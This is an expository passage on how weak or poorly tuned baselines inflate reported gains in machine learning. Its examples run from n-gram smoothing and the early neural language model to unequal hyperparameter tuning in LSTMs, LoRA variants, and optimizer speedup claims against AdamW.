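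A difference in smoothing may not explain why two papers report different gains. Iyer and Ostendorf reported that sentence-mixture models reduced perplexity by about 19%, while Goodman got about 9% on similar data. They used Witten-Bell smoothing, and he used Katz and Kneser-Ney. Goodman doubted that smoothing was the reason, because sentence mixtures gave him about the same gain with Katz as with Kneser-Ney, although the two methods are very different. When he tested his techniques one at a time, only 5-grams gave clearly different results under the two methods.

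### The neural model of 2000

Results from a well-known early neural language model show how much of a published gain can come from the baseline. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000) trained a network that represents each word by a list of numbers (30 in the version Goodman describes). Their abstract reports a very significant improvement on "a state-of-the-art trigram model". The best neural model had a perplexity of 258, about 25% below the trigram's 348.

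The baseline trigram used deleted interpolation, which Jelinek and Mercer had published in 1980. Chen and Goodman's comparison had already appeared, so a better smoothing method was available. Bengio and colleagues gave Goodman their data so he could test other models with the same vocabulary, training text and test text. He first checked the baseline for mistakes by building his own trigram with simple interpolation. Its perplexity was 350.6, close to the published 348. When he changed only the smoothing, to Kneser-Ney, perplexity fell to 316.

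Goodman also tried models that group words into clusters, such as the days of the week. Clusters let a count-based model share information between similar words, which is roughly what the neural network does with its lists of numbers. A clustered 4-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing scored 271, as did a clustered 6-gram. He then mixed several clustered and unclustered n-grams into what he calls a "pull-out-all-the-stops" model, which scored 254.6. He left out the cache so that this model would have no more information than the neural network, which was given the previous five words. His model used only four, because the fifth hardly helped.

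The table shows the gain of the best neural model over each baseline. The first percentage, for example, is 1 − 258/348.

| Baseline | Perplexity | Neural model's gain in perplexity | Gain in bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trigram, deleted interpolation | 348 | 25.9% | 0.43 |
| Trigram, Kneser-Ney | 316 | 18.4% | 0.29 |
| Clustered 6-gram, Kneser-Ney | 271 | 4.8% | 0.07 |
| Goodman's best count-based mixture | 254.6 | −1.3% | −0.02 |

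Measured in bits, better smoothing alone removes about a third of the published gain. Clusters and a longer context remove another half, but these are changes to the model itself, so smoothing doesn't explain the whole difference. The last row is practically a tie. Goodman puts his lead at 2%, slightly more than the figures show, and calls it "meaningless".

Goodman nevertheless thought highly of the neural model, because it included the weak trigram. The score of 258 comes from mixing the network's predictions with those of the trigram that scored 348, and for rare words the mixture used only the trigram. The published comparison was therefore a good test of whether the network adds anything to that particular trigram, and the network clearly does. The rows with Kneser-Ney baselines are mismatched in the other direction, because the baseline has better smoothing while the neural model still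 contains the old trigram.

A fair test would use Kneser-Ney smoothing on both sides. Goodman didn't run that test, but he assumed that a better trigram would significantly improve the neural model, and concluded that its results "really are very good". Changing the smoothing improved the trigram by 0.14 bits per word. If a seventh of that gain had carried over to the mixture, it would have beaten Goodman's best model.

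It is uncertain how much of a better trigram's advantage would have carried over to Bengio and colleagues' mixture, because the n-gram model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the best one to combine with a neural network. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) mixed neural networks with several count-based models. On their own, a Kneser-Ney 5-gram had a perplexity of 67.6 and a 5-gram with Stupid Backoff, a crude method that doesn't discount the counts, had 87.9. Yet the best mixture gave Stupid Backoff a weight of 20% and Kneser-Ney only 6%. Bengio and colleagues' mixture, however, depended entirely on the trigram for rare words, so a better trigram should at least have improved the predictions for those words.

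Goodman's results for the network without the trigram are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A neural model with three words of context scored 291, about 7% worse than the clustered 4-gram's 271, but the clustered model included an ordinary n-gram, while the neural model was used on its own.

The trigram in the 2000 paper counts as a straw-man baseline for the claim of beating the state of the art. In the journal version, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) added stronger baselines, n-grams with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing and models based on word classes, and the neural network still did significantly better than the best of them.

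### When Kneser-Ney is the weak baseline

Results like these make interpolated Kneser-Ney a strong baseline, but it may not suit every n-gram comparison. Goodman wrote in 2001 that he knew of no case in which another smoothing method did better, but his experiments ignored memory. A full n-gram model is often too large for a phone or a fast speech recogniser, so developers prune it. A common method, entropy pruning, drops the sequences whose removal changes the model's predictions least.

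*Study on Interaction between Entropy Pruning and Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (2010) reports that heavy pruning reverses the ranking. Roark, Allauzen and Riley (2013) reprint the 2010 results for 4-grams trained on 128 million words of broadcast news in *Smoothed marginal distribution constraints for language modeling*. Chelba and colleagues found the same reversal for 5-grams on their benchmark of about 0.8 billion words. In both cases, pruning left between 1% and 2% of the n-grams.

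| Training text | Smoothing | Perplexity of full model | Perplexity after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | Katz | 119.8 | 198.1 |
| Broadcast news | Modified Kneser-Ney, interpolated | 112.8 | 270.7 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | Katz | 79.9 | 127.5 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | Kneser-Ney, interpolated | 67.6 | 243.2 |

On the benchmark, Kneser-Ney's perplexity starts 15% lower than Katz's and ends 91% higher. The problem is specific to Kneser-Ney. On broadcast news, the perplexities of the other methods, including Witten-Bell and absolute discounting, all rose from around 120 to around 200.

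Roark and colleagues trace the damage to the feature that makes Kneser-Ney so good in a full model. Its estimates for short contexts work only when the model keeps the longer sequences it was built with. If pruning removed the pair "San Francisco", the model would predict "Francisco" after "San" from the number of different words that precede "Francisco", which is one, and the probability would be far too low. A Katz model would make a better guess because it would fall back on how often "Francisco" occurs. Pruning is unlikely to remove such a common pair, but it removes millions of rarer ones.

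Pruning programs also tend to remove the wrong sequences from a Kneser-Ney model. They use the model's short-context estimates to work out how common each context is, but in a Kneser-Ney model these estimates don't measure that. *Pruning of KN-smoothed models* (Stolcke, 2010), a message to users of the widely used language-modelling toolkit SRILM, announced an option that takes this information from a separate model with different smoothing. Roark and colleagues developed a method that applies the idea behind Kneser-Ney to a model that was built with different smoothing and then pruned. The method lowered both perplexity and speech-recognition errors in heavily pruned models, but it can't repair a Kneser-Ney model that has already been pruned.

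An author who proposes a compact language model could therefore choose Kneser-Ney for its reputation and end up with a straw-man baseline. If a new model of the same size as the pruned 5-grams had a perplexity of 120 on the benchmark, it would beat pruned Kneser-Ney by 51% but pruned Katz by only 6%.

Count cutoffs also make a model smaller, but in Chen and Goodman's tests they seemed to shrink the differences between smoothing methods. The tests removed either the trigrams that occurred once or both the bigrams and trigrams that occurred once. Kneser-Ney remained the best method and the order of the others hardly changed. Smaller differences would make sense because cutoffs remove the low counts, where Kneser-Ney has its main advantage. Goodman later wrote that most practical systems used high cutoffs and that "with high count cutoffs, smoothing doesn't matter". He gives no experiment for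 this, and he and Chen had tested only low cutoffs, so the claim is an extrapolation from their results.

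## Unequal tuning of the new method and the old

Researchers who develop a new method usually try many hyperparameter settings to get it to work. They often run the baseline with the settings from its original paper, or copy its published score. The new method then gets dozens of chances at a good score, while the baseline gets one or a few. This is the baseline nerfing that Leech and colleagues describe, and it can make an idea that does nothing look like a convincing improvement.

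### The best of n trials

Suppose a researcher tries n settings and reports the best score. Let F(v) be the probability that a single trial scores v or less. The best of n independent trials is v or less only if all of them are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V_1,\ldots,V_n)] = \int v\; d\big(F(v)^n\big)$$

This rises with n even though the method stays the same. The table gives the values for normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the chance that the best of n trials beats the best of five trials of an identical method. This chance is n/(n + 5), because each of the n + 5 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

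| Trials | Expected best score | Chance of beating an identical method with 5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 80% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 95% |

If a new method is identical to its baseline but gets 50 tuning trials to the baseline's 5, its best score will be about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average. With a standard deviation of two accuracy points, a paper would report a gain of about 2.2 points. Going from 1 trial to 5 adds slightly more than going from 5 to 50, so a baseline that gets a single run is at the greatest disadvantage.

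Real scores are rarely normally distributed. Accuracy has a ceiling, and bad settings can make training fail altogether, so the expected best score usually levels off sooner than in the table.

It also matters why the trials differ. If some settings are really better than others, the tuned method will keep its high score when rerun, and the only mistake is not tuning the baseline as thoroughly. If the trials differ by luck, such as the choice of random seed, the gain will mostly disappear on a second run. A fresh test set removes only the luck that comes from the development set and does not correct for unequal search.

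### Reporting the score against the tuning budget

The remedy that Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed is to report the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. This costs no extra training, because the scores from a random search are enough to estimate the whole curve. Their estimate replaces F with the observed proportions:

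$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\big)$$

Suppose five trials score 30, 34, 36, 38 and 40. For a budget of one trial, the estimate is the average, 35.6. For a budget of two, the five scores get weights of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the estimate is 37.5.

Dodge and colleagues tried this on the task of sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of word counts, and a convolutional neural network. The network's best accuracy on the development set was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression, so it would have ranked first in a normal results table. But with up to about ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. It also took 1.6 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, while the network took 39 seconds on a graphics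 card, so logistic regression would compare even better if the budget were measured in time instead of trials.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in published work. An earlier study had concluded that using the output of a pretrained language model called ELMo, with the model left unchanged, works better than fine-tuning it. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion for tuning budgets between about six hours and a day. Fine-tuning was better with ten days, and leaving ELMo out entirely was better with under two hours.

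In another case, Dodge and colleagues estimated how many random trials each model in a published comparison would need to match its reported score. The estimates ranged from 2 for the simplest baseline to 20 for the model the original paper proposed. This suggests unequal tuning but doesn't prove it, because the original paper didn't describe its search and they had to guess the ranges of settings. All the models beat their published scores when given a large budget, and their ranking changed with the budget.

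Authors seldom gave readers enough information to notice such problems. Readers need to know how much tuning was done, which they can't work out from the best settings alone. In a random sample of 50 papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

When two methods get different tuning budgets and the one with the smaller budget wins, a reader can still conclude that it is better, since more tuning would only help it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee fairness either, because researchers know from experience which settings suit a familiar method and can search a narrower range for it. There may be no way to count that experience as trials.

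Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula above makes the estimated curves too low on average for any budget above one trial, because it can count the same trial more than once. In the five-trial example, averaging the better score over all pairs of different trials gives 38.0 instead of 37.5. This error can reverse a ranking. In a simulation with samples of 25 trials, at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, the estimate ranked a simple network above a more complex one that was actually better.

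Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one varied most from sample to sample. The small number of trials is probably a more serious problem. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the data that Tang and colleagues used. The two samples led to opposite conclusions about whether the complex network ever overtakes the simple one, and the choice of estimator made little difference.

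Lourie and colleagues therefore worked out confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability. Their example compares DeBERTaV3, a pretrained language model, with its predecessor DeBERTa, using 48 trials for each. The 80% bands didn't overlap, which they count as strong evidence that the newer model is better at every budget. So a few dozen trials per method can be enough to show which is better when the difference is large, but may not be when it is small.

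### The old network that beat its successors

In 2017, unequal tuning turned out to explain much of the apparent progress in neural language models. The standard baseline was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. Papers on newer designs had reported much better perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. These designs included the recurrent highway network, which does several steps of processing per word, and NAS (neural architecture search), whose internal structure a program had chosen based on its performance on the same data set.

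Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three designs in the same way. They fixed the number of parameters at 10 or 24 million and let Google Vizier, an automatic tuner, choose the other settings. These were the learning rate, the division of parameters between parts of the network, and several settings that stop a network from memorising its training text. Vizier uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next, and it needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

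| Design | Published perplexity, with parameters | Tuned, 10 million | Tuned, 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |

The LSTM ranked last in the published results and first in the tuned ones. At the larger size, the tuned score was better than the published one by 0.24 bits per word for the LSTM, 0.10 for NAS and 0.07 for the highway network. The LSTM's gain isn't purely from tuning, because Melis and colleagues also used more layers and a slightly different structure. But the published LSTM in the table isn't an unfairly old version, because it already had the two most important recent improvements. A 2014 LSTM without them scored 78.4.

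To find out how much of this could be luck, they retrained the best models with different random starting points. The variation on the Penn Treebank was equivalent to about 0.4 perplexity. After allowing for other sources of noise, they concluded that a gap of 1.0 is robust. The reruns also showed that the tuner had mostly found good settings rather than lucky runs. Its best scores on the development set were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, whereas the best of 1,500 trials that differed only by luck would be more than three standard deviations better.

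By that standard, the LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the highway network is reliable, but its lead of 1.4 over NAS is less reliable than it looks. Melis and colleagues ran separate searches for LSTMs with one, two and four layers but tested only one depth for each rival, which gave the LSTM three chances at a good score. With one layer each, the LSTM and NAS tied, at 59.5 and 59.7, but the one-layer LSTM clearly won at 10 million parameters.

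They also admit that their setup might favour LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it thoroughly, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". This would explain why the highway network had so little left to gain.

A second data set, WikiText-2, consists of Wikipedia articles and is about twice the size of the Penn Treebank. Earlier researchers had usually reused their Penn Treebank settings on it. When Melis and colleagues did this with a one-layer LSTM of 24 million parameters, its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning the same design on WikiText-2 reduced this by 14%, to 65.9. Researchers who tuned a new method on WikiText-2 and compared it with the LSTM with borrowed settings could have credited that whole reduction to their method.

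The LSTM also did well without Google's tuner. In parallel work, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reported scores of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2 for a three-layer LSTM, the AWD-LSTM, without the cache that they tested separately. They chose the settings by trial and error and expected a finer search to improve the scores further. They also introduced new ways to prevent memorisation and a new training procedure, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. It does confirm that a standard LSTM could beat the published scores of its supposed successors.

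Most researchers could not run thousands of trials per design. Melis and colleagues suggested "leagues" with fixed computing budgets, but offered no practical way around the problem. Their LSTM result also became hard to use fairly as a baseline. As Dodge and colleagues point out, a new model that loses to it with a smaller tuning budget may just need more tuning, so only a win would be informative.

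### Plain LoRA and its rivals

Much the same thing has happened with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the cheap fine-tuning method that appeared earlier as a baseline for steering. Large language models consist mostly of big tables of numbers, called weight matrices. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. For an input x, the output becomes

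$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA\,x$$

where α is a scaling factor and r, the rank, is the narrow dimension of A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Researchers have published dozens of LoRA variants that they claim beat plain LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 of these papers had tuned the plain version. They counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values. By that standard 46 papers had not tuned it, though a few of them had tried two values. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the rank and the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment). Even three values is hardly a thorough search, and many of the papers that did tune reported only the best result, without showing that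 their range included the best setting for each method.

Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. They varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude on mathematics problems with Qwen3-0.6B, and the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. They also tested four of the variants on larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and the gaps in their main comparisons stayed below two points.

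Their results for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, show how a fixed learning rate can create a gain. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that starts A and B from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, whereas plain LoRA starts with B at zero. The figures are percentages of mathematics problems solved, averaged over three runs with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
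|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.000063 | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods could report that PiSSA solves 50% more problems. That learning rate suits PiSSA much better than the other method, though the comparison would look fair because both had the same settings. When each method uses its own best learning rate, the remaining lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

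*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on GSM8K. At the lowest learning rate, 0.000001, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. With the learning rate tuned for each method, the best variant scored 75.59% and plain LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of the 1,319 in the test set.

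### Why the methods need different learning rates

The best learning rate depends on how sharply the model's error curves as its parameters change. Take a single parameter θ whose error is λθ²/2, where λ measures the curvature and the best value of θ is 0. The slope at θ is λθ, so a training step with learning rate η gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\lambda\theta = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

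On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step. A much smaller rate approaches it slowly, and a rate above 2/λ moves further from it with each step. A model with many parameters has a different curvature in each direction, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate.

LoRA variants that initialize A and B differently start training at points with different curvature. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA starts with about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower. LoRA-GA starts with up to 100 times the curvature, but its best learning rate was only 18 times lower. The rule that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to curvature therefore predicts the direction of the difference better than its size, which isn't surprising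 because the curvature was measured only at the start of training.

He and colleagues give a related explanation for plain LoRA's poor results at low learning rates. Because one of its two matrices starts at zero, the other receives no adjustment at first, and early progress is slow. LoRA-GA's first adjustments are about 100 times larger. If the learning rate is low and training is short, plain LoRA learns little, but a higher learning rate makes up for the slow start.

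Batch size can have a similar effect. PiSSA starts from the strongest components of the weight matrix and another variant, MiLoRA, from the weakest, yet both were reported to bring gains on apparently the same tests. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, traced the contradiction to the smaller batches used for MiLoRA in the original experiments. In their own tests, MiLoRA beat PiSSA with small batches but lost to it with large ones. Plain LoRA beat both on mathematics when each method used its best batch size.

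The re-evaluations disagree about how much batch size matters. Lee and Lee found that it can change accuracy by more than ten points, even though they tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between batches of 16 and 128 after tuning, and accuracy declined only at 256 and above. Part of the reason may be that Lee and Lee trained on each example once, so larger batches meant fewer weight updates.

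These studies undermine the large gains measured for LoRA variants at a single learning rate, but they don't show that every variant is useless. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose authors searched widely over learning rates and still reported a gain of about two points. Some variants may also better preserve the model's existing knowledge, which accuracy on a new task doesn't measure. None of the studies tested models larger than 13 billion parameters.

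### When a method works without tuning

A reasonable objection to all this is that many users lack the resources for a search, so a method that works at the first attempt is more useful to them than one that needs 50 trials to reach the same score. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes this argument for training algorithms and proposes counting the effort of tuning as part of a method's performance. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), which compares such algorithms, accordingly includes a budget of one run.

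The objection is right about what users need, but it supports the claim that a method is easier to tune, which concerns small budgets, whereas most authors claim that their method reaches a higher accuracy, which concerns well-tuned models. The curve of expected score against budget can test both claims. Lee and colleagues tried twelve learning rates on Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 64. In their results, PiSSA's expected lead over plain LoRA is 1.8 points with one learning rate picked at random, 0.6 points with the best of five different rates, and 0.2 points with the best of all twelve. PiSSA may therefore have an advantage for people who do little tuning, even though it has practically none for people who tune well.

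That advantage depends on the range of learning rates. Leaving out the four lowest reduces PiSSA's lead for a single random choice from 1.8 points to 0.4, so someone who already knows that plain LoRA needs a fairly high learning rate would gain little by switching. A method can also be robust to changes in one setting but not another. In He and colleagues' tests, LoRA-GA handled very large batches better than plain LoRA, but its accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they turned on dropout, a common technique that randomly blanks out some of the input during training.

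Good results from a single fixed setting are weak evidence that a method works without tuning, because someone had to choose that setting. If the authors chose it while developing the new method, they tuned the method without counting the trials. Choosing which method to publish can have the same effect, because a search over methods can replace a search over settings. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of trying 1,000 methods on a few tasks and finding one that works "without much tuning".

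The same work recommends treating the tuning procedure as part of the method, so that one algorithm tuned in two ways counts as two methods. Authors who claim their method needs no tuning would then have to fix its default settings in advance and test them on tasks not used to choose them. The baseline would need defaults chosen with equal care, which for plain LoRA means a learning rate that suits it.

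## Claims of faster training: the AdamW baseline

Papers on pretraining often claim faster training instead of a better final score, for example that a new method reaches the same loss with half the training text. Such a speedup could save a lot of money, because pretraining usually accounts for most of the cost of training a large language model. It made up over 95% of the cost for DeepSeek V3, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The baseline in these papers is almost always the AdamW optimizer, and a poor learning rate for AdamW can be enough to make a new method look twice as fast.

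### What an optimizer does

An optimizer is the rule that sets how far each parameter moves after each batch of training text. The training program first computes the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error for every parameter. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its slope, so a learning rate small enough for parameters with steep slopes hardly moves the others.

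AdamW corrects for this by keeping two running averages for each parameter, m for the slope g and v for its square:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{new}}}+\epsilon}$$

Here w is the parameter, η the learning rate and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one parameter's slope is always 10 and another's is always 0.001, the fraction is about 1 for both, so both move by about η. If a slope keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. The factor 1 − ηλ applies weight decay of strength λ, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. The full version also corrects m and v during the first steps, when the averages cover few steps.

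AdamW has been the standard for nearly a decade, partly for practical reasons. It treats each parameter separately, so developers can split the work over any number of processors (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). Its strongest rivals, Muon and SOAP, need a whole weight matrix at once. Muon averages the gradient of a matrix over successive steps, factors the average into UΣVᵀ and updates the weights with UVᵀ alone. Σ holds the strength of each direction in the gradient, so dropping it stops a few strong directions from dominating the update. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates in which its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam's scaling there and rotates the result back.

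### How researchers measure a speedup

The usual measure compares the number of training tokens, D, that each optimizer needs to reach the same loss L:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}(L)}{D_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy on held-out text, usually computed with natural logarithms. Researchers rarely have an AdamW run that ends at exactly the loss they want to match, so Wen and colleagues fit a curve of the form αD⁻ᴮ + β to AdamW's results for each model size, where D is the number of training tokens. They then use the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach that loss.

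This measure is very sensitive to small differences in loss. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated computation. When Wen and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 193 billion tokens, AdamW reached a loss of 2.752 and Muon reached 2.748. This 0.4% reduction in perplexity amounts to a speedup of about 1.1 times. An AdamW run that ends with a slightly higher loss than it should can therefore make another optimizer look much faster.

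A speedup in tokens also overstates the speedup in time for optimizers like Muon and SOAP, because they need extra computation at each step. Good code can keep this overhead below 10%, but if it were close to 10%, a token speedup of 1.1 would save almost no time.

### The earlier case of LAMB

A similar dispute arose over LAMB, a 2019 variant of Adam for training with very large batches. Its inventors used it to pretrain BERT and claimed that Adam couldn't match it at batch sizes above 16,384. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (*A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, 2021) tuned Adam with weight decay for the same task and compared its scores on a reading-comprehension test with those published for LAMB.

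| Batch size | Training steps | LAMB, published | Adam, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |

Tuning probably doesn't explain all of Adam's improvement, because the original baseline used BERT's public code, which left out Adam's correction for the first steps and had a jump in its learning-rate schedule. Nado and colleagues' results refute the claim that Adam can't keep up with LAMB at these batch sizes. They don't show that Adam is the better optimizer, since only Adam was tuned for this comparison.

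### Retuning AdamW

Wen and colleagues list ten newer optimizers with published speedups over AdamW. The claimed speedup is 1.4 times for SOAP, 3 times for DION and 2 times for each of the other eight, including Muon, Sophia and MARS. Their own study, first posted in September 2025 and revised in October 2026, tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 1 to 8 times the compute-optimal amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

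For AdamW, they tuned eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They changed one at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and training length. In six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed between combinations. This method can miss improvements that require changing two hyperparameters together, but it is far more thorough than the usual practice of choosing them by hand.

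Many papers, including an earlier one by Wen and several of the same colleagues, had copied a learning rate of 0.0006 from GPT-3's recipe. The result most damaging to the earlier claims is that changing only this setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. In the full search, the best learning rate for a model of about that size was 0.008, 13 times the copied value.

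| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup found by Wen and colleagues | AdamW baseline behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters | Learning rate of at most about 0.0006 |
| MARS | 2 | Small (under 1.2 on average for optimizers of its type) | Similar to Sophia's |
| Muon | 2 | 1.2 to 1.4 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters | Learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009 |
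| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 0.3 and 0.5 billion parameters | Tuned separately |

SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim held up best. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text. Wen and colleagues found that incomplete shuffling makes high learning rates unstable, so the best rate in that code was much too low for properly shuffled text. The claimed twofold speedup for Muon comes from Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Muon's inventors had measured a speedup of about 1.3 times in their early tests.

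At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was hardly better than NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW that uses Nesterov momentum. After the longest training runs, Muon's loss was 2.748 and NAdamW's was 2.749. Of the three, AdamW had the highest average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, with 67.15% against 66.98% for Muon and 66.70% for NAdamW.

### Why equal settings can be unfair

Two optimizers can need very different settings, as PiSSA and plain LoRA do. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Lion uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so it moves every parameter by the full learning rate, while AdamW takes smaller steps when recent gradients partly cancel out. Lion therefore tends to need a lower learning rate. Each step shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so a lower learning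 rate needs a higher weight decay to have the same effect. This probably explains much of the difference.

The schedule that raises and lowers the learning rate during training can matter just as much. Nado and colleagues compared two optimizers, LARS and Nesterov momentum, on image recognition and changed only how the learning rate rose at the start. LARS won by 75.97% to 75.79% when the rate rose in a straight line, but Nesterov momentum won by 75.92% to 75.69% when it rose slowly at first and then faster. A comparison using either schedule alone would have looked fair, even though the choice of schedule determined the winner.

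Comparisons made before training ends can also mislead. A high learning rate keeps the parameters bouncing around, which keeps the loss high, and much of the improvement comes when the rate falls towards zero at the end. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the rate falls. Some settings also lower the loss quickly at first but then stop helping.

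A researcher can't measure AdamW's performance on 50 billion tokens from the halfway point of a run planned for 100 billion. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than it would be at the end of a run planned for 50 billion. Moonshot AI compared Muon and AdamW on a larger model using runs in which the learning rate had not fully decayed, and Wen and colleagues think this may have significantly favoured Muon.

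### Does Muon's lead shrink as models grow?

The most disputed finding in Wen and colleagues' study is that the speedup falls to 1.1. They fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that at 7 billion parameters, with the compute-optimal amount of text, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model was about a sixth of that size.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the gain shrinks because researchers choose poor settings for AdamW's alternatives on larger models, where thorough tuning takes too much compute. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used formulas to adjust the settings for larger ones. One formula, μP, adjusts each matrix's learning rate to its dimensions, so that a training step has about the same effect in wide and narrow models. The other sets the fraction of each weight that weight decay removes per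 step in inverse proportion to the model's width. With both formulas, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

When Qiu and colleagues left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the gain quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x. To check that AdamW wasn't under-tuned, they halved and doubled its learning rate and weight decay on the larger models, and neither change helped.

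This shows that poor scaling can shrink the gain, but not that it did so in the study by Wen and colleagues, who had tuned Muon's learning rate at several model sizes. But their published settings partly support the objection. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the compute-optimal amount of text, they list 20 AdamW runs, two Muon runs with different learning rates and one SOAP run. SOAP had a higher loss than AdamW there (2.940 against 2.905) but beat it in all the longer runs, which suggests that SOAP's settings in the shorter run were poor.

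The study also kept Muon's weight decay at 0.1, because tests on smaller models had suggested that it didn't need retuning. Those tests accepted a loss up to 0.0064 above the best result, while Muon's lead over AdamW in the longest run was only 0.004. Retuning the weight decay could therefore have given Muon a larger lead. At this model size, the challengers may have been less well tuned than AdamW.

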